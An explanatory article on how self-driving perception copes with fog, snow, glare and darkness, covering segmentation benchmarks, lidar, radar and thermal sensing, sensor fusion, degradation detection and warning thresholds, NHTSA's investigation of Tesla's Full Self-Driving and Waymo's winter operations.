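Wei and colleagues trained a model on pictures from a video game and tested it on three sets of real street pictures. Their method, Rein, scored 64.3% on average, compared with 61.7% for retraining the whole model and 61.1% for leaving it frozen. Retraining every weight on a small dataset can erase some of what the model learned from the much larger dataset it first learned from. With more synthetic data, Rein reached 78.4% on Cityscapes without using any real street pictures at this stage of training. Adding about 186 real pictures, a sixteenth of the Cityscapes training set, raised this to 82.5%. A few real pictures can therefore add something that synthetic ones lack, at least in clear weather.

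Wei and colleagues report that Rein, trained on Cityscapes alone, scores 77.6% on ACDC's test pictures. That would beat both ICM and HRNet trained with ACDC's labels, but later papers give Rein only about 70%. The difference is largest at night, when Rein scores 71% in the original paper and 56% in the later ones. A caption in *SoMA* (2024) suggests that the later figures come from the validation pictures, which could explain part of the difference. Rein's original scores for night and snow also reappear in later tables as its scores for snow and fog, so someone may have mixed up the columns.

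Comparisons between Rein and its successors are safer when they use the later figures throughout. SoMA changes only the minor components of each weight matrix. MFuser, from *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025), combines a vision model with one pretrained on pictures and text. SIFR, from *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026), also combines two such models and reduces the influence of broad, gradual changes in brightness and contrast. All four methods trained only on Cityscapes:

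| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein (2023) | 79% | 56% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| SoMA (2024) | 84% | 52% | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| MFuser (2025) | 82% | 58% | 79% | 75% | 73% |
| SIFR (October 2026) | 84% | 58% | 74% | 75% | 73% |

Fog and snow now reduce these models' accuracy far less than they reduce HRNet's, but night scores have risen by only 2 points since Rein. *Stronger, Steadier & Superior* (2025), which adds depth information, reports a larger night gain of 4.5 points over Rein.

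Strong sensor noise is another weakness. At the highest level of one kind of artificial noise, Rein scored 6% on Cityscapes, while HGFormer, an older network, scored 27%. Rein did better than HGFormer in artificial snow and fog, though. Dark images contain more noise than bright ones, so this weakness could matter at night, although the test used extreme noise.

Freezing the pretrained weights helps preserve accuracy in clear weather. The main drawback is that a model with 300 million weights is hard to run many times a second on a car's computer. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, reports that most methods of this kind freeze the model, though one, VLTSeg, retrains all of it.

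### Using image cleaning only in training

In FogDrive, removing fog before detection recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and training on foggy images recovered much more. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) argues against cleaning images in the car because cleaning delays the result, can smooth away fine detail, and passes any errors on to the segmentation network.

One system reconstructs clear images from foggy ones during training, but not while the car is driving. A small side network receives a foggy image and learns to produce features from which another network can reconstruct the clear one. After training, the developers remove the reconstruction network and keep the side network, which passes its features to the segmentation network.

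Artificial fog with about 150 metres' visibility lowered the score of DDRNet, a fast segmentation network, from 78% to 56%. Networks with added reconstruction scored about 74% in this fog, less than 3 points below their scores in clear air. Their clear-air scores must therefore have been about 77%, only slightly below DDRNet's. The comparison does not separate the benefit of reconstruction from that of training on fog.

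After further training on ACDC's labels, a version of the system scored 75.1% on the test pictures, the same as HRNet. The complete networks have only 5 to 40 million weights and run in real time on a small computer designed for robots and vehicles.

### How fog and snow affect lidar and radar

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness does not blind it. Fog does weaken it, because the pulse has to cross the fog twice. The share of the pulse's energy that survives the trip to an object at distance R and back is

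exp(−2αR)

where α (alpha) measures the density of the fog, like β in the formula for cameras. With visibility of 100 metres, α is 0.03 per metre. A car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast in a camera image, but only 5% of the lidar signal survives the fog.

Lidar may still do as well as a camera or better in the same fog, because it can separate echoes by time, while a camera has to find the car against the added brightness of the fog. Light from a car 50 metres away takes 333 nanoseconds to return, and light from fog 5 metres away takes 33. Lidar can detect a weak echo from the car if it is stronger than the noise. But if the fog's echo is stronger than the car's, the lidar may report a point in the fog and miss the car. In FogDrive's dense fog, about 1% of the signal would remain after travelling 36 metres and back.

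Snowflakes are much larger than fog droplets, and a single flake can return a clear echo, which the lidar records as a point in mid-air. Software can delete isolated points, but it may also delete the few points from a distant pedestrian. If a flake blocks only part of the beam, one pulse can produce two echoes, one from the flake and one from a car behind it. A lidar that records several echoes per pulse can keep both.

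Radar works in fog because its wavelength is much larger than the fog droplets, so they scatter very little of the signal. A car radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, while fog droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. Heavy rain does weaken the signal, because raindrops can be several millimetres across, and so does wet snow on the radar's cover.

Radar's long wavelength also limits detail. An antenna can separate two objects only if the angle between them, in radians, is at least roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is about 0.04 radians, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. By comparison, the beams of the lidar in FogDrive are 35 centimetres apart vertically at that distance. In radar data, a pedestrian beside a parked car may merge with it, and is even harder to find because metal reflects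 radio waves strongly and a person reflects them weakly. Radar also returns echoes from bridges and metal covers in the road, which software may mistake for obstacles.

### Clean glass and thermal cameras

Heaters and wipers reduce information loss at the lens. A heater melts ice and prevents condensation. Melting a 1-millimetre layer of ice on a 10-square-centimetre lens cover takes about 300 joules, or 30 seconds with a 10-watt heater if no heat escapes. A wiper with washer fluid can also remove salt and mud. Neither helps with fog or snow farther away, but the small test of an air curtain suggests that clearing the lens can recover many missed detections.

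A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off as heat. Headlights hardly affect it, and it works without street lighting. A coat with a surface temperature of 5 °C gives off roughly 16% more heat radiation than a wall at −5 °C, so a pedestrian stands out on a winter night. On a summer evening, clothing and asphalt may be the same temperature, and then the contrast disappears.

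Thermal cameras detect thermal radiation, which usually passes through haze and light fog better than visible light. This advantage shrinks in dense fog because the droplets are about as large as the radiation's wavelength. Ordinary windscreen glass blocks thermal radiation, so the camera has to be mounted outside or behind a special window. It cannot distinguish a sign's letters from their background when both are equally warm, and it does not detect the colour of a traffic light.

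### When another sensor makes detection worse

In principle, software with an extra sensor can always match software without it by ignoring the sensor. In practice, it has to learn when to do so. Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead. Radar measures 40 metres, but the camera's estimate in haze is 50. A standard way to combine them weights each measurement by the inverse of its expected squared error:

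d = (d₁/σ₁² + d₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two measurements, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their expected errors. If both expected errors are set to 1 metre, as in clear weather, the result is 45 metres, which is worse than using radar alone. If the camera's is set to 10 metres, the result is 40.1 metres. Extra sensors therefore help only if the software weights each one according to the weather.

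In the 2020 steering experiment, when glare damaged the camera image, networks using both a camera and lidar drove worse than one using only lidar. The *Seeing Through Fog* project, from the same year, tried to avoid this problem by giving more weight, in each part of the scene, to the sensor whose measurement contained more detail. Its network was trained only on clear weather, but combining sensors still improved its results in real fog and snow.

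More recent results from FogDrive are less encouraging. Panwar and colleagues compared the lidar-only detector TransFusion-L with BEVFusion, which uses lidar and cameras. Across four training sets and three fog densities, TransFusion-L had the higher average precision in 10 of 12 cases. With the largest training set, it scored 76% in dense fog and BEVFusion scored 72%. The detectors differ in design, so the camera may not have caused the difference, but adding it did not guarantee an improvement.

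In another experiment, the team added radar to a detector that used a camera and lidar:

| Sensors | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 76.8% | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 77.8% | 77.3% | 66.3% |

Adding radar helped least in dense fog, where it should have helped most if it were compensating for what the fog hid. The version with radar also received more training, which could explain some or all of the improvement. However, the test may understate what radar can do, because the simulated radar faced forwards, covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles, and did not record how strongly each object reflected. The simulation also assumed that fog leaves the radar signal unchanged, which is reasonable but was not tested.

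Recordings made in real snow provide stronger evidence that a second sensor helps. In the *S2R-Bench* recordings from Beijing, a lidar-based detector scored more than twice as high in light snow as a camera-based one. The two detectors also differed in design, so not all of this gap comes from the sensors. In the K-Radar recordings, a radar-based detector held up better in sleet and heavy snow than a lidar-based one.

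### Should a car drive on cameras alone?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended removing radar by pointing out that people drive with their eyes and brains. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he argued that cameras and neural networks are therefore the only way to a general solution. He also wrote that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). Supporters of this approach add that cheap cameras on millions of cars collect more varied data than a small fleet with expensive sensors.

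The comparison with human drivers shows that sight can be enough for driving when people can see. People also crash in dense fog, so the comparison doesn't show that cameras are enough there. Drivers can also lower a sun visor, move their heads to see around a dirty patch on the windscreen, or decide to stop.

Musk's point about conflicting sensors has some support. Yan and colleagues note that camera, lidar and radar observations become inconsistent with one another in bad weather. The FogDrive and steering results also suggest that combining sensors can lower accuracy. But this is a reason to combine them better, and it does not make the camera more reliable in fog. The radars on older Teslas also produced much less detail than the best current ones, so a judgement from 2021 may no longer apply.

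The case for more training data is strong for unfamiliar scenes. Without training on any ACDC images, large pretrained models have scored roughly twice as high on ACDC as HRNet trained on clear-weather images. They still do much worse at night, and more data can't recover a car that fog or a saturated sensor has erased from the image. Li and colleagues say even web-scale collections contain few images of bad weather. Tesla's cars record much more of it, but the company has not published detection scores by type of weather that would show how much this helps.

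The case for extra sensors is that they fail for different reasons than cameras do. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of vehicles in a set of scenes. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss only 1% of vehicles, but if they miss the same vehicles, the radar adds nothing. Cameras and lidar both use light and both fail in dense fog, so their misses are less independent there than in darkness. Jalopnik's claim that low visibility has little effect on lidar is wrong for dense fog, though the same claim about radar would be close to true.

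A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle will also brake for the false alarms of both. If each sensor reports a phantom obstacle once every 1,000 kilometres, the car would brake for one about once every 500 kilometres. Braking only when both sensors detect an obstacle would remove most false alarms, but the car would then miss any vehicle that either sensor missed.

The best sensor to add depends on what the camera is missing:

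| What the camera is missing | What could supply it |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead in dense fog | Radar |
| Unlit obstacle at night | Lidar, or a thermal camera if it is warm |
| Pedestrian in front of low sun | Lidar or a thermal camera |
| Lane lines under snow | HD map, with lidar to find the car's position |
| Colour of a traffic light in glare | Another camera or a connected signal |

Tesla's software lost track of or failed to detect vehicles ahead in the crashes NHTSA is investigating. Radar is well suited to detecting such vehicles, so Jalopnik's view that it would have helped is plausible, but nobody has tested this on those crashes.

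A camera-only car can also make up for a shorter range of vision by driving more slowly. Suppose it has a one-second reaction time and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. If its cameras can reliably detect a stopped car only 25 metres ahead in fog, it can drive no faster than about 39 km/h. With a radar that detects the same car at 100 metres, it could drive at 88 km/h if vehicles were the only hazard. The lower limit might still apply for pedestrians, whom radar detects less reliably. On a motorway, driving at 39 km/h is dangerous because a lorry behind may not slow down. The camera-only car may have to leave the motorway before the fog thickens, which it can do only if it detects in time that its range of vision is shrinking.

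## Can a car tell when it can no longer see?

A detector can give the same output, no vehicles, whether the road is empty or fog is hiding a lorry. The car therefore needs a separate check, called degradation detection, that its cameras still work well enough for its current speed.

### Dirt on the lens or fog on the road?

A blocked lens is the easier problem to detect. Software can divide the picture into tiles and measure how sharp each one is, for example by averaging the differences between neighbouring pixels. As the car moves, kerbs, shadows and parked cars pass through most tiles. A tile that stays blurred for half a minute while those around it keep changing probably has dirt in front of it. Tiles that normally show sky look smooth even through a clean lens, so the software compares each tile's sharpness with its usual level.

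Cameras with overlapping views help a car tell a dirty lens from fog. If the left camera records a sharp kerb where the front camera records a grey patch, something is covering the front camera's lens. Fog would blur the kerb in both pictures. Water can condense between the lens and its outer cover, where no wiper reaches. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this happens to Tesla's cameras in cold or humid weather and that the software sometimes fails to detect it. The article is critical and gives no figures for the problem.

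To estimate how dense the fog is, software can use the fog formula in reverse. The difference in brightness between a lane line and the asphalt beside it shrinks by exp(−βd). Suppose the difference is 60 levels at 20 metres and 18 levels at 60 metres. If the paint is equally bright in both places, then

β = ln(60/18)/(60 − 20) ≈ 0.03 per metre

which means a visibility of about 100 metres. A worn line at 60 metres would produce the same result in clear air, so the software has to average over many markings, posts and vehicles. On a snow-covered road, it has fewer of these to use.

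A detector can miss many vehicles well within the estimated visibility distance, as happened in FogDrive's simulated scenes, so a safe speed cannot be set directly from that estimate. The developer has to measure how far the detector is reliable at each fog density and limit the car's speed accordingly.

### When networks or sensors disagree

Separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, so disagreement between them can serve as a warning. Suppose two networks classify a patch of an image as road or pavement. If both give road a probability of 50%, the patch is ambiguous. If one gives road 95% and the other 5%, both predictions are confident and one is badly wrong. The average is 50% in both cases, so the average alone can't show whether the networks disagree.

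A common measure takes the entropy of the averaged answer and subtracts the average entropy of the separate answers. For the ambiguous patch, this is 0.69 − 0.69, or zero. For the disputed one, it is 0.69 − 0.20, or 0.49. The measure fails when the networks all make the same mistake. For example, if none of them trained on snow, they may all label a white verge as road, and the measure stays close to zero.

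A car can check its camera against radar, which is less likely to make the same mistakes because it is a different kind of sensor. Suppose the camera normally detects 95% of the vehicles that radar tracks, but has detected only 12 of the last 20. If misses were independent, a working camera would miss eight or more of 20 about three times in a million, so something is probably wrong. The comparison does not show which sensor is at fault, because radar makes errors too. It also works only when there are other vehicles on the road to detect.

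A camera-only car can compare its cameras with one another, but the same fog affects all of them. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA linked the choice of sensors to the system's ability to detect poor visibility. Tesla developed its degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in 2021, according to NHTSA.

### Objects and scenes outside the training data

A segmentation network has no class for a sofa lying on the road. Fishyscapes, a 2019 benchmark, tests whether software can mark such objects pixel by pixel. It uses both photographs of real obstacles and street pictures with unfamiliar objects pasted in. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, uses only real photographs and has separate tests for unfamiliar objects anywhere in the picture and for obstacles on the road.

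The simplest method marks every pixel for which the network's highest class probability is low. It marks many harmless pixels along the edges of familiar objects, where two classes have similar probabilities, and it misses unfamiliar objects when the network gives a wrong class a high probability. The method's average precision was 28% on the first SegmentMeIfYouCan test. By 2023, the best methods had passed 90%. Some of these methods use a network to divide a picture into regions and give each region a class, then mark the pixels that fit none of the known classes.

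Both benchmarks also measure false alarms at the threshold that finds 95% of the unfamiliar pixels. If software wrongly marks 2% of ordinary pixels at that threshold, a two-megapixel picture will contain about 40,000 false alarms. These do little harm when they are scattered along the edges of buildings, but a cluster on the road looks like an obstacle, and the car may brake unnecessarily.

Most of the test pictures show a clearly visible odd object, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a method can detect fog. To detect bad weather, software can compare a summary of the whole picture, such as its contrast, with the same summary of the training pictures. If the training pictures' contrast averages 50 levels with a standard deviation of 10, a foggy picture with a contrast of 15 is 3.5 standard deviations below the average.

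The warning is sometimes unnecessary, because a network may handle its first snowy street well. Failing to warn of danger is a worse error. Fog can look much like the overcast sky in thousands of training pictures, so the software may treat it as familiar. To find out how often each error occurs, the developer has to test the check on labelled pictures of bad weather and count both the unnecessary warnings and the objects the detector missed without a warning.

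### Missed warnings and false alarms

Each of these checks produces a score, and the developer decides how bad the score must be to trigger a warning. Suppose a fleet drives for 100,000 minutes, and its cameras are dangerously degraded in 100 of them. For the other minutes, the table uses assumed false-alarm rates of 2%, 0.5% and 0.1%, each for a different threshold.

| Threshold | Degraded minutes detected | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Driving time per false alarm |
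|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 50 minutes |
| Medium | 85 | 15 | 500 | 3.3 hours |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 17 hours |

With the low threshold, only one warning in 22 is genuine, and drivers may learn to ignore them all. If the car brakes at every warning, the driver behind may run into it. The high threshold avoids most of these problems but misses 30 of the 100 dangerous minutes.

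The software can also wait until the score has been bad for, say, two seconds. This removes false alarms caused by a shadow or a splash of water, but a car on a motorway travels about 60 metres in that time.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the figures that would show where it set this balance, including the thresholds and the numbers of correct warnings, false alarms and misses for two versions of its software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency also wants details of any change since April 2023 that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether that change led to more misses.

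A developer can also make each false alarm less annoying. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. However, a driver who is looking away may not notice a silent alert when the system's vision really is degraded. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still respond.

### Why the warning must come before the obstacle appears

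If a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking, a car moving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 90 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 30²/(2 × 7), or 64 metres, so the car needs 154 metres in all to stop.

If fog hides a stopped lorry until it is 60 metres away, a warning triggered by the lorry comes 94 metres too late. The system therefore has to warn about the fog while the road ahead still appears empty. Some drivers will find this warning pointless, because most stretches of foggy road have no stopped lorry.

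Glare leaves even less time to react than fog, which often thickens over several seconds, because low sun can fill the image within a few frames as the car leaves a bend or a tunnel. But the sun's position is predictable, so a car could use the time and the direction of the road to slow down ahead of a bend that faces the sunset, before its camera saturates.

UN Regulation 157 gives the driver of a Level 3 car at least 10 seconds to take over before the car normally begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres in that time. Driver assistance has no such period, because the driver is supposed to be watching the road already.

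Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) explains that people become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving well. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, in which case a silent yellow alert would not have woken him. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far indicates that poor visibility played a part.

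### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and now includes models from 2025 and 2026. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

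NHTSA has narrowed the question since 2024. It first described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and now describes it as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect impaired cameras and warn the driver. Poor perception in fog is therefore only part of the case, because a system with limited vision can still warn its driver in time.

According to NHTSA, the system in the crashes it reviewed did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system detected no problem or warned the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In its July letter, NHTSA said that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD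 or that they needed to intervene.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The analysis doesn't establish whether the update would have prevented any of those three, and it suggests that the other six needed a different remedy. When it upgraded the investigation, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency is concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

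An engineering analysis is not a finding of defect. NHTSA typically completes one within 18 months, Electrek reports, which in this case would be by September 2027. The agency then either closes the case or seeks a recall.

The nine crashes also don't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven in those conditions. Nine crashes in 1 million miles of fog and glare would be alarming, while nine in 1 billion miles might be fewer than human drivers have. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by driving mode and model but not by weather, so the answer could give a rate for FSD as a whole but not for FSD in fog. The fatal crash also happened before the period the request covers.

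The count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA opened a separate audit of numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

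According to NHTSA, Tesla claimed in an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon counting" breakthrough eliminates camera degradation from glare. If the feature gives the network the sensor's raw counts, it could preserve some detail in glare, but it could not restore saturated pixels.

Tesla presented the feature to NHTSA on 22 July 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked material secret because it reveals how the cameras process data, including measurements taken in low visibility. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim against those measurements. NHTSA has since asked which cars have the feature, how Tesla tested it, whether it would have improved detection in each crash, and whether Tesla changed the warning thresholds because of it. Higher thresholds would be reasonable if the cameras cope better with glare, but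 dangerous otherwise.

In the same letter, NHTSA requests everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document is not public. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Fred Lambert infers from the title alone that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. The title does not specify which radar Tesla studied, in what conditions, or how often it helped.

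Lambert has also published private messages in which Elon Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". Musk added that no such radar existed at the time, and that ordinary radar made the combined system less safe. Lambert replied that high-resolution radars were already available, but Musk did not respond to that point. Lambert presents the messages as an admission that radar with cameras is safer, but Musk conceded that only for high-resolution radar.

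Tesla's public position on bad weather is inconsistent. Its website states that FSD (Supervised) requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But Tesla has also posted that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk has written that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about its struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes these posts has less reason to watch the road closely in thick fog, when the system most needs supervision.

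NHTSA originally wanted Tesla to answer all 24 requests by 12 August 2026. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. Tesla's answers are not public. In October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way.

### Do automated cars crash more in bad light or bad weather?

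Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. In most situations, vehicles with automated driving were less likely to crash than human-driven ones. The exceptions were at dawn or dusk, when the researchers estimated their odds of crashing at 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles, and during turns, when the estimate was 1.98 times.

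The result for dawn and dusk fits what is known about cameras and low sun, but the study has no mileage figures to confirm it. Suppose automated cars drive 20% of their miles at dawn or dusk, human drivers drive 5% of theirs then, and neither group is more likely to crash at that time than at any other. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk are then 0.20/0.80 for automated cars and 0.05/0.95 for human drivers. The odds for automated cars are 4.75 times as high, even though the light had no effect on either group's crash risk. Matching can remove differences in recorded circumstances such as road type, but not in how many miles each group drives at dawn or dusk.

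Reporting rules add another bias. Companies that test automated cars in California have to report even light contact with another vehicle, while human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. This inflates the number of automated crashes relative to human ones, and it distorts the comparison at dusk if human drivers are more likely to report a crash at some times of day than at others. The crashes date from 2022 or earlier, so the cars used much older software and sensors than those in use today.

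Newer figures cover far more driving but do not settle the question. Waymo claims lower crash rates, but these are averages over all light and weather. The Los Angeles Times sorted the incidents in Waymo's reports to NHTSA by injury and found that the vast majority caused none. For Tesla, late reports and inconsistent labels limit what anyone can conclude from the counts. A useful comparison would need both crashes and miles driven in each condition, for automated and human-driven cars on the same roads. Fleet operators could produce the data for automated cars by matching each car's position and time with weather records.

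### Stopping, or not setting out

A driverless car has to leave the affected road or stop when conditions fall outside its operational design domain (ODD). If the only limit is 150 metres of visibility and the car's estimate varies between 140 and 160, the car would keep stopping and starting. A developer can avoid this with two limits, for example by stopping the car below 150 metres and letting it resume only above 250.

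TNW reports that Waymo's cars are designed to stop safely when conditions deteriorate, which the company has compared to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. Where the car stops matters a great deal. A human driver approaching at 80 km/h needs 63 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If fog limits visibility to 50 metres and the self-driving car has stopped in its lane, that driver would hit it at about 46 km/h. A lay-by or side street is much safer, but the car has to find one using sensors that the fog has impaired. This is easier if it starts looking early and has a map of suitable places.

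Forecasts let an operator act even earlier. If snow could begin at 4 p.m. and trips last up to 40 minutes, the last passenger has to get in by 3:20 p.m. If the snow never comes, the operator loses several hours of service, so acting on forecasts involves the same balance between misses and false alarms as warnings in the car. In the Bay Area's November storms, Waymo paused service once after streets had begun to flood, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports, and once in advance.

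The owner of a private car with driver assistance decides whether to set out in fog, since there is no fleet operator to keep the car off the road. The owner may rely on the manufacturer's advertising to judge what the system can do.

### Is Waymo driving in snow?

Waymo has been preparing for snow for several years. In November 2025, when it began driving in Minneapolis, Waymo (2025) said it had made great progress towards operating in heavier snow and was still validating its sixth-generation system. The company told Denver7 that its taxis had "years of experience navigating snow" (*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, 2026). Denver's winter was warm and dry that year, so the cars there, which still had people in the driver's seat, encountered less snow than usual. Waymo planned to make up for this with data from snowier cities.

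Waymo opened driverless rides in Denver in September 2026, with dozens of cars in an area of 60 square miles (155 square kilometres), according to Prentzel (2026). The cars are Ojais, Waymo's newest model, which has improved sensor cleaning. A car that can wash its own lens may not have to stop when it detects dirt there.

TNW reports that Denver gets about 142 centimetres of snow a year, while Nashville, previously the coldest city in Waymo's service, gets less than 13. The 30-year average at Denver's airport is lower, at 119 centimetres. When Waymo opened its Denver service, it did not say whether the cars would carry passengers in snow. The Los Angeles Times reported on 23 November 2026 that the company was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions.
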